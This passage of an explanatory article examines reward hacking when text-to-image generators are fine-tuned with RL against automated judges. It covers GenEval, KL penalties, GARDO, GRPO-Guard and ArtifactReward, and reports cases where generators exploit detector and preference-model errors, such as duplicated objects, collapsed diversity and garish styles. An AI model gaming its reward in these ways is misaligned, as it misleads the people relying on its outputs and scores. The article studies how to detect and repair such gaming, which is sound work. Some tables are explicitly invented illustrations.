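where p is an image's probability after training and p_start its probability before. Suppose the generator is equally likely to make a side-by-side image that scores 0.95 and an overlapping one that scores 0.90. With β at 0.04, the side-by-side image becomes 3.5 times as likely as the other. With β at 0.01, it becomes 148 times as likely. (GRPO's normalisation changes the scale of the rewards, so these figures only illustrate the effect.)

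If the two images score equally, the penalty keeps the generator making them in their starting ratio. Without a penalty, the generator could stop making one of them and lose no reward. A toy experiment by He and colleagues, with several separate clusters of high reward, shows this kind of collapse. Training with a weak penalty reached only some of the clusters, and a strong penalty kept training from raising the reward.

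The GenEval reward may affect layout especially strongly. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the reward depends mainly on an image's semantic structure, which forms in the early, noisy steps of generation. Layout is part of that structure, so the steps that matter most for the score probably also fix where objects go. The paper's method concentrates sampling on those steps and reaches a GenEval score of 0.97. Auxiliary evaluations suggest that the gains don't come from more aggressive reward hacking, though the paper concedes that its method doesn't eliminate hacking.

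### Measuring diversity

He and colleagues measure diversity with DINOv3, a vision model that turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. They take a group of images made from the same prompt and compare every pair:

diversity = average over all pairs of (1 − cosine similarity of the two embeddings).

Identical images score 0. If three images of a giraffe have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the diversity is 0.2. He and colleagues evidently multiply their figures by 100, so they would report this as 20.

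The GARDO paper trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the GenEval reward, then tested it on DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts, with four images per prompt. In the table, DiffusionNFT is a training method quite different from GRPO, and GARDO is the paper's own modification, which can be added to either.

| Training | Steps | GenEval score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.63 | 21.84 |
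| GRPO, no KL penalty | 2,000 | 0.95 | 15.6 |
| GRPO, weak KL penalty, no division by standard deviation | 2,000 | 0.81 | 21.73 |
| GRPO with GARDO | 2,000 | 0.95 | 24.95 |
| DiffusionNFT, no KL penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 11.78 |
| DiffusionNFT, KL penalty | 400 | 0.72 | 13.87 |
| DiffusionNFT with GARDO | 400 | 0.95 | 14.57 |

Without a penalty, GRPO cut diversity by 29% and DiffusionNFT cut it by 46%. With a weak penalty, GRPO kept almost all of the diversity but gained less on GenEval. The penalty helped DiffusionNFT much less, which still lost over a third of the diversity while raising the GenEval score only to 0.72. Diversity can therefore fall even when the reward gain is small. It can also fall with rewards that don't use a detector, as it did when 600 steps of GRPO on text accuracy lowered it to 18.15.

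GARDO's diversity score of 24.95 may overstate how varied its images look. Its training favours high-scoring images whose DINOv3 embeddings differ from the others in their group, and the test also uses DINOv3 embeddings. Without this preference in training, the score was 19.98. Measuring diversity with another model's embeddings would show how much of the difference is visible variety.

The DrawBench prompts don't follow GenEval's formulas, so the loss of diversity spread beyond the kinds of prompt used in training. The figures don't cover prompts like "a bench left of a bear", where diversity could have fallen further.

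Some of the lost variety may have come from mistakes. If a generator used to put the bench on the wrong side in most images, correcting this makes the images more alike. A team should therefore compare the two generators using only images that people have judged correct. Each image for a prompt should also start from different noise, because shared noise would make both generators look less varied than they are.

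### Measuring layout

An embedding reflects much more than layout. Four pictures of a giraffe on the left and a bench on the right can have quite different embeddings if one is set in a desert, one in snow, one in a city and one in a park. The diversity score could therefore stay high even if the generator always puts the objects in the same places.

The average can also hide repetition. Suppose the four images form two identical pairs, and each image is at a distance of 0.33 from both images in the other pair. Two of the six distances are 0 and four are 0.33, so diversity is 0.22, about the same as for the untrained generator, despite there being only two different pictures. Because the score compares only images made from the same prompt, it also can't detect when different prompts produce the same layout, such as a dog beside a car and a cup beside a laptop.

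Box positions reveal this directly. For each object, the team records the centre of its box as a fraction of the image's width and height, along with the share of the image that the box covers. It then calculates the averages and standard deviations over all the prompts with the same relation. An invented result for correct images from "left of" prompts might look like this:

| Measure | Starting generator | Trained generator |
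|---|---|---|
| Embedding diversity | 22 | 21 |
| Horizontal centre of the left object, average | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Horizontal centre of the left object, standard deviation | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Share of the image covered by the left object, average | 14% | 30% |
| Images in which the two boxes overlap | 35% | 4% |

Embedding diversity has hardly changed, but the trained generator puts nearly every left-hand object in the same place, makes it twice as large and almost never overlaps it with its neighbour. Restricting the comparison to correct images matters here too, because placing one object to the left of another limits where any generator can put them.

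It is best to have people draw the boxes for a sample of the images, because the detector used in training may miss small or half-hidden objects, which would make the starting generator's layouts look more uniform than they are. Boxes also leave out pose and camera angle, so printing the images for about twenty prompts in a grid helps to show whether anything else repeats.

### When a plain picture is a fair answer

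The prompt "a photo of a cow" specifies only a cow. A large cow in the middle of a field is a reasonable response, and many people would choose it over a distant cow behind a fence. A team could argue that training with a detector reward has only made its generator produce the obvious picture for a simple prompt.

The simpler scenes didn't come with a general loss of prompt-following. After Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro with Grounding DINO as the reward, GPT-4o's rating of how well its images matched their prompts on the WISE benchmark rose from 0.24 to 0.29 for the smaller version and from 0.43 to 0.44 for the larger. Unlike "a photo of a cow", WISE's prompts call for knowledge of the world, such as what people traditionally eat at the Mid-Autumn Festival.

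To test the argument, the team can use prompts that describe something other than the plain picture, such as "a cow far away on a hillside, behind a crowded market" or "a faded red bench in thick fog, with a bear half hidden behind it", and have people judge whether the requested background and arrangement appear. If the starting generator succeeds on 60 prompts out of 100 and the trained one on 58, training has probably changed only what the generator does when the prompt doesn't specify the background or arrangement. If the trained one succeeds on 35 and keeps drawing large cows in the middle of the frame, it has lost some of its ability to produce other compositions. The detector used in training can't replace the human judges, because it may miss the distant cow and fail an image that followed the prompt.

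For preference rewards, the *Pref-GRPO* experiments come close to such a test. They include UniGenBench, a 600-prompt benchmark in which Gemini 2.5 Pro judges whether each image meets specific requests, including those for a style or layout. After training on HPSv2, FLUX.1-dev's style score fell from 83.9 to 75.2 and its layout score from 71.8 to 67.9. The drop in the style score suggests that training changed more than the colours used when a prompt names no style.

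After training on UnifiedReward, by contrast, both scores rose, to 86.1 for style and 73.5 for layout, even though the images drifted towards dark ones. So a generator's usual look can change visibly without making it worse at following instructions. On 40 examples of each type, Gemini's judgments matched the majority of five people 90% of the time for style and 83% for layout, so the drop in layout is less certain than the drop in style.

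A generator can pass this test and still repeat the same layout when the prompt is plain. One large cow in a field is a reasonable image for a plain prompt, but someone who asks for ten images usually wants ten different ones to choose from. The team therefore needs the box statistics for plain prompts even if the trained generator can produce every unusual arrangement on request.

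## Telling gaming from real improvement

A generator's reward can rise because it follows prompts better, because it exploits the judge, or for both reasons at once. The runs with and without a KL penalty by Liu and colleagues show how little the reward reveals. Both raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95, but DeQA and four other scoring models separate the two generators:

| Score | Before training | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
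|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval (the training reward) | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeQA | 4.07 | 4.01 | 2.77 |
| Aesthetic Score | 5.39 | 5.25 | 4.93 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 22.37 | 21.16 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.33 | 3.51 | 2.94 |

All the scores below the first row come from images for DrawBench's varied prompts. They show that the run without the penalty did damage, but the generator may still have learned something useful, since a smeared picture can contain exactly the four giraffes requested. A team therefore has to check both whether the generator follows prompts better and what it now does worse.

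Four checks help, listed roughly in order of the effort they take. The team can plot the reward against scores from judges that weren't used in training, inspect the highest-scoring images, test the generator on prompts written in a different form, and have people rate pairs of images without knowing which generator made which.

### Plotting the reward against held-out judges

The first check is to save the generator at regular intervals, make images from a fixed set of prompts and score them with several judges. Gaming shows up when the reward keeps rising while the other scores start to fall. Two training methods should be compared at the same reward rather than after the same number of steps, because a method that only learns more slowly would look safer at any given step. The run with the KL penalty, for example, took longer to reach a reward of 0.95.

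Hong and colleagues made such plots for two versions of Janus-Pro, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained each with four reward settings: HPS, Grounding DINO, the two together, and ORM. Training took about 3,000 steps, or three passes through the prompts. Of the eight scores they tracked, HPS, Aesthetic Score, PickScore and DeQA measure appeal and quality, Grounding DINO, ORM and VQAScore measure the match with the prompt, and UnifiedReward measures both.

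In the smaller version, training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised the reward but lowered the preference, aesthetic and DeQA scores. Training on HPS raised HPS and Aesthetic Score but lowered the scores for matching the prompt. The plots for the HPS run stop at step 1,200, and its scores began to collapse soon after. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any reward. The larger version followed similar trends.

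Hong and colleagues conclude that the generators optimised narrowly for their rewards instead of truly improving. Their best evidence is the VQAScore curves. VQAScore measures the same goal as Grounding DINO and ORM, so it should have risen if the images matched their prompts better.

Their results on WISE fit that conclusion less well. WISE has 1,000 prompts, and its overall score combines GPT-4o's ratings of consistency with the prompt (70%), realism (20%) and aesthetics (10%).

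| Version | Reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | none | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.278 |
| 1B | HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.359 |
| 1B | Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.329 |
| 1B | HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.379 |
| 1B | ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.370 |
| 7B | none | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
| 7B | HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 |
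| 7B | Grounding DINO | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 | 0.469 |
| 7B | HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 | 0.516 |
| 7B | ORM | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 | 0.485 |

In the smaller version, every reward raised all three ratings. In the larger version, using Grounding DINO as the reward left the overall score flat and lowered realism, while ORM and the combined reward still raised all three.

Some of these differences could be chance. A rating between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. With one image for each of 1,000 prompts, two equally good generators would therefore rarely differ by more than about 0.044. By this cautious standard, Grounding DINO's gains in consistency and realism at 1B are too large to be chance, but its loss of 0.030 in realism at 7B may not be. HPS at 7B is a clearer case of harm, since realism fell by 0.073. (This calculation doesn't cover how much a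 repeat of the training itself would have varied.)

Two further benchmarks show some benefit from training on Grounding DINO. On one, which uses two fine-tuned judges, the rating for how well images match the prompt rose from 0.506 to 0.537 at 1B and from 0.542 to 0.557 at 7B. On the other, EvalAlign, the score for faithfulness, which covers whether an image's contents are plausible, rose from 0.764 to 0.783 at 1B and from 0.869 to 0.896 at 7B. ORM lowered faithfulness slightly in both versions, although GPT-4o rated its images more realistic.

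These judges are all automatic and may fail to detect the duplicated limbs that Hong and colleagues found by eye. But none of them served as a reward, so it is hard to attribute every rise in their scores to gaming. Most likely, the same runs produced both real improvement and gaming, and the weaker generator had more room to improve. Why VQAScore didn't also rise remains unexplained.

### How much gaming occurred in Flow-GRPO

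Liu and colleagues report "very little reward hacking" for their method, Flow-GRPO. Wang and colleagues trained the same generator with Flow-GRPO on the same GenEval reward and report that image quality collapsed. After 1,860 steps the GenEval score was 0.94, but their average of three preference models' scores had fallen to 84% of its starting value. They call such images unusable in practice.

The KL penalty explains most of this disagreement. Wang and colleagues left it out of their main experiments, though their results table labels the run simply as Flow-GRPO. The three scores that both papers report changed as follows during GenEval training:

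| Score | Liu and colleagues, with penalty | Liu and colleagues, without penalty | Wang and colleagues, without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | +0.03 | −1.18 | −1.1 |
| ImageReward | +0.16 | −0.43 | −0.21 |
| UnifiedReward | +0.18 | −0.39 | −0.26 |

The two papers used different prompts for these scores, so the sizes of the changes aren't strictly comparable. But without the penalty, all three scores fell in both papers. The claim of very little hacking is about the run with the penalty, so Wang and colleagues' result doesn't contradict it.

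Wang and colleagues' paper doesn't independently confirm that the penalty prevents the collapse on GenEval. It shares five authors with Liu and colleagues' paper, and the evidence for that effect comes from Liu and colleagues' own pair of runs. In a supplement, Wang and colleagues did compare training with and without the penalty, at the same strength of 0.04, but only for rendering text. There the penalty slowed Flow-GRPO substantially, and adding their modification, GRPO-Guard, gave better image quality than the penalty alone.

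The "very little" claim also has limits, which Liu and colleagues partly acknowledge. They say hacking still occurs for certain prompts, which an average can hide. The steady DeQA score supports their claim about overall image quality, but it is weak evidence about whether images contain extra legs or fused bodies, as the test on clean and malformed images showed.

### When judges share errors

A held-out judge can confirm a false gain if it makes the same mistakes as the training judge. In the earlier invented case, a judge mistakes vases for cups. The prompt is "a table and a cup". Before training, 40 out of 100 images show a cup, 20 show a vase instead and 40 show neither. After training, 40 still show a cup, but 50 show a vase and 10 show neither.

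The training judge and both held-out judges each accept 95% of the images with a cup and 10% of those with neither a cup nor a vase. Of the images with a vase, the training judge accepts 90%, one held-out judge accepts 80%, and the other accepts 10%.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Images that really show a cup | 40 | 40 |
| Accepted by the training judge | 60 | 84 |
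| Accepted by the held-out judge that also mistakes vases for cups | 58 | 79 |
| Accepted by the held-out judge that doesn't | 44 | 44 |

One held-out judge shows a gain of 21 points even though the generator hasn't improved. Adding judges with the same fault would only make the false gain look more credible.

A team can look for shared errors before training, using the test images that people have checked. It calculates how often the held-out judge accepts images that the training judge wrongly accepted, and compares that rate with the held-out judge's overall false-positive rate. In the example, the judge that mistakes vases for cups accepts 33% of all cupless images, but 67% of those that the training judge accepted. For the other judge, both figures are 10%. These figures assume that the judges' errors are independent within each kind of image. The comparison covers only the kinds of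 image in the test set, so the team should repeat it with images from the trained generator.

When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a KL penalty, all four held-out scores rose: DeQA from 4.07 to 4.16, Aesthetic Score from 5.39 to 6.15, ImageReward from 0.87 to 1.24 and UnifiedReward from 3.33 to 3.57. But the images had converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. The researchers suggest that the scores still rose because PickScore overlaps with the evaluation measures.

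Wang and colleagues' own PickScore run without a penalty produced nearly identical faces and distorted bodies, even though their average of three other scores rose to 1.16 times its starting value. Those scores rate one image at a time, so they can't measure whether eight images share a face. Distorted bodies are visible in a single image, but the average rose despite them.

Judges with a common origin are especially likely to share errors. PickScore, HPSv2 and Aesthetic Score all build on CLIP, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated judges. Judges with different designs are safer but can still share errors. Grounding DINO is a detector and ORM is a vision-language model, yet both usually gave clean and malformed images the same score. When Hong and colleagues trained the larger Janus-Pro on Grounding DINO, its ORM score rose too. This increase is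 some evidence that the images contained the requested objects, but hardly any that the objects were well formed.

### Inspecting the highest-scoring images

People who inspect the images can notice faults that nobody thought to measure. At a GenEval score of 0.95, almost every image has the top score, so reviewers can't follow the usual advice to start with the images that the reward ranks highest, where a successful trick should appear. They can instead inspect a random sample of the top-scoring images, plus those that a held-out judge scores lowest.

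It should also print several images for each prompt, made from different noise, which is how the repeated faces were discovered. Images from successive stages of training also help, because a gradual change, such as lettering that takes up more and more of the picture, is easy to miss in the final images alone.

Wang and colleagues examined the finished picture that the generator predicts at each denoising step. In a generator that had hacked its reward, the predictions at the early, noisy steps already had a fixed layout and contained little besides the main subjects, such as a dog and a table. At the late steps, the generator could no longer refine details, and noise remained in the final image. This pattern shows that the damage affects both composition and fine detail, so sharpening the images afterwards wouldn't repair it.

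Inspection is a poor way to estimate how common a fault is. Someone who expects duplicated cows will remember the images that have them, and papers print their most striking examples. Once the team has identified a fault, it should measure how common it is with a blind count, like the hand count of objects. Inspection can also miss a failure that looks fine, such as a clean picture of five giraffes when the prompt specified four.

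### Prompts of another form

Liu and colleagues generated their training prompts with GenEval's own scripts. They removed any prompt that also appeared in the test, even if its two objects were in the opposite order, but the training and test prompts still have the same form. A generator could therefore do well on "a photo of a bench left of a bear" without being able to handle the same request worded differently.

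In their first test of generalisation, they trained the generator on 60 kinds of object and tested it on 20 others. The overall GenEval score rose from 0.64 to 0.90, and the position score from 0.26 to 0.84, so the generator hadn't merely memorised arrangements of particular objects. But the prompt wording and the detector stayed the same, so the test can't rule out that the generator gamed the detector.

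T2I-CompBench++ is a harder test, because its prompts differ much more from the training prompts. Counting is only one of its categories:

| Category | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the picture plane | 0.285 | 0.545 |
| Position in depth | 0.374 | 0.447 |
| Number | 0.593 | 0.675 |
| Colour | 0.799 | 0.838 |
| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 |
| Non-spatial relations | 0.315 | 0.320 |

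How much these figures add depends on what produced the scores, which Liu and colleagues don't specify. The benchmark uses UniDet, the detector that accepted the picture with a second turtle, to score the number of objects and their position in the picture plane. Scores for position in depth probably rely on a detector too. A detector's boxes don't record shape or texture, so another kind of model must score those, and probably colour as well.

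The largest gain by far is thus in a category that a detector scores. The generator would show this pattern if it had learned arrangements that make objects easy for detectors in general to detect, such as two large objects well apart. It would also show this pattern if it had really learned positions, because 7 in every 17 training prompts were about position. UniDet can be fooled, but errors peculiar to GenEval's detector can't explain the gain.

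The smaller rises in colour and shape suggest that gaming isn't the whole explanation, especially since the training prompts never mentioned shape. Texture didn't improve, but the generator wasn't trained on it either. Liu and colleagues don't report these results for the run without the KL penalty, so we don't know how much of its 0.95 score reflects real skill.

### Training on prompts like the test's

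A generator's score can drop on new prompts even if it hasn't gamed the reward, because it may have learned to draw exactly what the test's prompts ask for, but only when they have that form. Xie, Darrell and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Reconstruction Alignment Improves Unified Multimodal Models* using BLIP3o-60k, a set of prompts paired with images made by GPT-4o. They found that 7,000 of its pairs nearly duplicate GenEval's templates, and they trained Harmon-1.5B, a model that both interprets and generates images, on the set with and without those pairs.

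| Training data | GenEval | DPGBench |
|---|---|---|
| none | 72.9 | 80.93 |
| all of BLIP3o-60k | 84.95 | 85.19 |
| BLIP3o-60k without the 7,000 pairs | 80.88 | 85.24 |

Removing the 7,000 pairs eliminated about a third of the GenEval gain but hardly changed the score on DPGBench, which uses longer and more detailed prompts. The drop on GenEval therefore probably isn't due to the smaller amount of training data.

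In this training, the generator learned by imitating example images, so it had no reward to game. Xie and colleagues call the higher GenEval score inflated, which is fair if the score is meant to measure general ability. But the extra images that passed may have shown the right objects in the right places, which would be a real improvement for someone who needs pictures of a bench left of a bear.

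This matters for Flow-GRPO because all of its GenEval training prompts had the same form as the test prompts, compared with about one in nine of the pairs in BLIP3o-60k. To distinguish a narrow skill from gaming, a team can have people judge images generated from GenEval's prompts and from reworded ones, such as "a bear, with a bench on its left". The figures below are invented and show the percentage of images judged correct.

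| Generator | Detector, GenEval's wording | People, GenEval's wording | People, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 63 | 65 | 60 |
| improved in general | 95 | 93 | 88 |
| improved only on the test's form | 95 | 93 | 62 |
| gamed the detector | 95 | 67 | 61 |

Disagreement between the detector and people about the same images suggests gaming, while a narrow skill is more likely if people's own verdicts differ between the original and new wordings of a prompt. A real run may well show both. The new wording must ask for the same content, because adding fog or a crowd makes a prompt harder for any generator.

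### Blind ratings by people

Wang and colleagues had people compare 100 pairs of images on quality, how well they matched the prompt, and overall merit. One image in each pair came from ordinary training without a KL penalty and the other from GRPO-Guard. They report a clear preference for GRPO-Guard on quality and overall merit but don't claim one on matching the prompt, which is consistent with the nearly equal GenEval scores of 0.94 and 0.95. These ratings support the finding that ordinary training did avoidable damage. They can't show whether either method improved on the starting generator, because the comparison included none of its images.

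To decide whether to keep a trained generator, a team should show raters its images beside the starting generator's for the same prompts, in random order. Raters should say separately which image fits the prompt better and which looks better, since a single overall choice can hide a gain in one and a loss in the other. With 100 pairs and no ties, a generator must win at least 61 for the result to be unlikely to arise by chance.

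Raters also make mistakes. They may overlook a fifth giraffe unless someone asks them to count, and they may prefer vivid colours, which is probably how HPS acquired that preference. A rare fault may also be absent from a hundred pairs. If 2% of the trained generator's images contain a fused body, there is a 13% chance that none of the 100 sampled images will. Raters can't notice a loss of variety either, because each pair contains just one image from each generator. Showing them two grids of images, each made by one generator from the same prompt, would reveal a repeated face, even one that could win every pairwise comparison.

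## Choosing a repair

Once a team knows how its generator has gamed the reward, it can limit how far training moves the generator, add another reward, penalise the particular trick or improve the judge. Limiting how far the generator moves makes the judge's errors harder to exploit but doesn't correct them. Unlike a penalty for a known trick, it also works against faults that nobody has noticed.

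### The KL penalty

The most common limit is the KL penalty. With it, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_start),

where π is the generator in training, π_start is its starting version and β is the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is an average over the images that π makes, in which each image contributes the logarithm of how many times more probable it has become. If every image had become ten times as probable, the divergence would be 2.3. With β at 0.04, that would cost 0.09 in reward.

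The probability of a whole image is hard to calculate, so training applies the penalty to single denoising steps. Each step adds noise of a known size to a predicted average, which gives the divergence a simple form:

KL for one step = ‖μ − μ_start‖² / (2σ²Δt).

Here μ and μ_start are the averages that the two versions predict from the same half-finished image, and σ²Δt is the variance of the added noise.

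The penalty slows training. He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the GenEval reward with DiffusionNFT and scored the results with several other models, including HPSv3, a newer version of the preference model HPS.

| Training | Steps | GenEval | Aesthetic Score | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.63 | 5.07 | 22.40 | 9.70 |
| no penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 4.23 | 21.85 | 5.66 |
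| KL penalty | 400 | 0.72 | 4.87 | 22.54 | 11.51 |
| KL penalty | 1,200 | 0.90 | 4.55 | 21.96 | 10.04 |

With the penalty, the generator still hadn't reached a GenEval score of 0.94 after three times as many steps. Between steps 400 and 1,200, its GenEval score rose by 0.18 while the other three scores fell, two of them to below their starting values. Even so, the penalty reduced the damage as well as delaying it. At a GenEval score of 0.90, HPSv3 was still slightly above its starting value, whereas without the penalty it had fallen by 4 points by the time GenEval reached 0.94.

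The penalty also holds back real improvement. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained with GRPO on prompts for one to nine objects. After 2,000 steps, counting accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.77 without a penalty, to 0.56 with β at 0.01 and to 0.41 with β at 0.04. On prompts for ten objects, which weren't in the training set, the three generators reached 0.28, 0.27 and 0.09. One GRPO step took about 49 seconds on their eight A800 processors, so 2,000 steps take about 27 hours. If a penalty tripled the number of steps, training would take more than three days.

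### Why a limit doesn't correct the judge

The penalty depends on how probable an image was at the start, not on whether the judge scored it correctly. Under the formula for the best possible penalised generator, images with equal rewards keep their starting ratio. If the judge that accepts a vase as a cup gives both pictures the same reward, a generator that began by drawing two vases for every cup would still do so after training, even if it had stopped drawing empty tables.

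By the same reasoning, the penalty protects best against images the starting generator would almost never have made, such as smeared textures or a scene covered in writing, and poorly against tricks that look ordinary. The starting generator often draws a herd for "a photo of a cow", so the trained generator can draw five cows without moving far from it. This may be why Liu and colleagues still saw hacking on certain prompts in the run where the penalty had preserved average image quality.

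### Limits that slow training less

Wang and colleagues trace part of the damage to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that doesn't work properly in image generators. For each denoising step, training divides the step's probability under the current generator by its probability under the version that made the image. Clipping should stop an update from pushing this ratio further from 1 once it passes a limit. The upper limit applies to images with a positive advantage, and the lower limit to images with a negative advantage.

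In these generators the logarithm of the ratio is

log r = −‖Δμ‖² / (2σ²Δt) − (Δμ · ε) / (σ√Δt),

where Δμ is the difference between the old and new predicted averages and ε is the random noise in that step. The second term averages zero, but the first is never positive, so the ratio tends to fall below 1. Suppose the log ratios at some step average −0.0002 with a standard deviation of 0.0001, and clipping begins at 0.0001 on either side of zero (the numbers are invented). Only about 0.1% of the images with positive advantages reach the upper limit, but about 84% of those with negative advantages pass the lower one. Training is then almost free to reinforce whatever scored well, including images that exploit the judge.

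GRPO-Guard adds the first term back and removes the scale factor, which leaves −Δμ · ε. This quantity is centred on zero, and its spread varies less from step to step. GRPO-Guard also evens out the size of the updates across steps, because the late, low-noise steps would otherwise dominate training.

Held-out preference models and human raters both favoured GRPO-Guard over ordinary training, but GRPO-Guard doesn't change the score any image receives. A judge that accepts five cows for "a photo of a cow" will still accept them when GRPO-Guard is used.

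He et al. tried a simpler repair. They stopped dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation, which avoids magnifying tiny differences in score and adds no computation. It helped only slightly. After GenEval training without a KL penalty, the change raised the final HPSv3 score from 6.73 to 6.91, still far below the starting 9.70, and lowered the GenEval score from 0.95 to 0.94.

Their main method, GARDO, keeps the KL penalty but applies it only to images whose rewards look suspicious. For each image, it calculates

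uncertainty = (share of other images it beats on the training reward) − (average share it beats on two other judges).

The two other judges are Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. An image that beats 90% of the others on the training reward, but only 20% and 30% on the other two, has an uncertainty of 0.9 minus their average of 0.25, or 0.65. GARDO penalises roughly the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty. It also replaces the reference version with the current generator at least every 100 steps, so that the penalty doesn't keep pulling the generator back to where it began.

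After 2,000 steps of GRPO on GenEval, GARDO matched the unpenalised score of 0.95. Aesthetic Score and ImageReward both ended slightly above their starting values, but GARDO used them to choose which images to penalise, so they aren't independent checks. HPSv3 and PickScore are better evidence. HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 9.27 with GARDO and to 6.73 with ordinary GRPO. PickScore fell from 22.40 to 22.34 with GARDO and to 21.92 with ordinary GRPO. So GARDO avoided most of the measured damage. In the counting experiment, it also matched the unpenalised accuracy of 0.77 and did better on ten objects, at 0.38.

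GARDO can still miss gaming. Once nearly all images get full marks from GenEval, they tie on the training reward, so their uncertainty depends almost entirely on the other two judges. Those judges measure appeal, so GARDO is unlikely to flag an attractive picture of five cows. Replacing the reference is also risky, because if the generator has already learned a trick by then, the penalty will keep it close to a version that uses the trick.

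### Combining rewards

A second reward helps only if it gives lower scores to the images that exploit the first. When Hong and colleagues combined HPS with Grounding DINO, the images still contained distorted and duplicated objects, as one would expect when neither reward reliably favours well-formed images.

Adding many rewards can make a generator worse. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev with several reward combinations, using 10,000 prompts from users of Arena, a site where people vote between pairs of AI outputs. Two language models not used for rewards in training, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4, compared each trained generator's images with the starting generator's on 1,000 other prompts. A win rate above 0.5 means the trained generator won more often than it lost.

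| Reward | Win rate, Gemini | Win rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| three to four standard rewards, in stages | 0.290 | 0.396 |
| checklist questions only | 0.366 | 0.367 |
| human preference only | 0.507 | 0.417 |
| preference and checklist | 0.589 | 0.557 |

The staged recipe always used PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, and added GenEval or text accuracy in some stages. It lost to the starting generator in most comparisons. The second row shows a plain question-answering reward, which is the share of about 18 yes-or-no questions per prompt that a vision-language model answered "yes". Trained on this reward alone, the generator produced washed-out images and dropped requested styles and scenery. Combining this reward with the preference model worked much better, probably because each penalises some faults that the other misses.

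A combined reward can also slow progress on the main task. He and colleagues tested a reward that weighted text accuracy at 0.8 and Aesthetic Score and ImageReward at 0.1 each. Text accuracy rose much more slowly than with GARDO, which uses the same two scores only to decide where to apply the penalty.

### A reward for well-formed objects

Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward to detect malformed objects, which the usual judges miss. It uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, without changing the model itself. Only the wording of the question improves:

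1. People label about 200 generated images as clean or malformed.
2. The model answers a starting question, "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?"
3. The software collects the images that the model got wrong. A language model then suggests why the question failed and writes new versions.
4. The software scores every version by the probability that the model gives to the correct labels, keeps the best ones and repeats the process.
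5. During training, the model answers the winning question about each image, and the reward is the normalised probability of "no".

In the paper's example, the final question lists irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction for the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 test pairs, with 2 ties, for an accuracy of 0.80. The best existing judge, ImageReward, reached 0.68. However, Hong and colleagues don't say that they kept the 200 images used to tune the question separate from the 404 test images. If the sets overlap, 0.80 is too high. It may be only slightly too high, since a short question can't encode 200 images, but tuning still selects whichever wording happened to suit those images best.

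The training results are stronger evidence, because their judges were not used in tuning or training. The table shows GPT-4o's WISE ratings for the larger Janus-Pro, without and with ArtifactReward. The last row combines HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM and another question-answering model.

| Main reward | Realism | Aesthetics | Consistency with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.653 → 0.582 | 0.416 → 0.426 |
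| Grounding DINO | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.544 → 0.547 | 0.445 → 0.447 |
| ORM | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.598 → 0.584 | 0.442 → 0.467 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.676 → 0.588 | 0.478 → 0.478 |
| four rewards | 0.593 → 0.645 | 0.673 → 0.600 | 0.466 → 0.495 |

All ten rises in realism, five for each size of Janus-Pro, exceed the 0.044 that chance could plausibly produce. None of the changes in consistency does, but consistency rose in nine of the ten comparisons, so a small real gain is plausible. On EvalAlign, the score for plausible content also rose in every comparison. For example, with Grounding DINO as the main reward, it rose from 0.783 to 0.895 for the smaller version.

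Aesthetic ratings fell wherever HPS was part of the reward. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated colour, and their example images do look less saturated. Less saturated colour may be a drawback for a team that wants vivid pictures, but it's a second benefit for one trying to remove garish colour.

The weight the new reward needs depends on the reward it is correcting. For the handbag and toaster, ORM gave the clean image 0.60 and the distorted one 1.0, while ArtifactReward gave them 0.79 and 0.44. With equal weights, the totals are 1.39 for the clean image and 1.44 for the distorted one, so training would still favour the distortion. ArtifactReward would need a weight of more than about 1.14 to reverse the order. Grounding DINO gave both images 0.9, so any positive weight would put the clean image ahead.

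ArtifactReward's question doesn't include the prompt, so the reward can't detect extra objects if they are well formed. An image of five realistic cows has no artefacts, even if the prompt asked for fewer. A generator could also raise this reward by drawing simpler scenes with fewer things to get wrong, so the team should keep measuring background detail and layout.

### Penalties for known tricks

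Ban and colleagues published a more targeted method in 2026. They first added questions about things that should be absent, because a reward for requested objects alone can encourage the generator to add things that make those objects easier to recognise. One prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, but the generator trained on preference and the checklist also put a solid wooden toy horse on the table.

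The new questions check for unrequested objects, scenery and decoration, but only when the prompt is strict. A prompt for a spaceship with no background is strict, while "cat in red moccasins" isn't, because it lets the generator add details. A language model labelled 3,140 of the 10,000 training prompts as strict. On a sample of 400 evaluation prompts, its strict-or-not labels matched people's 89.5% of the time.

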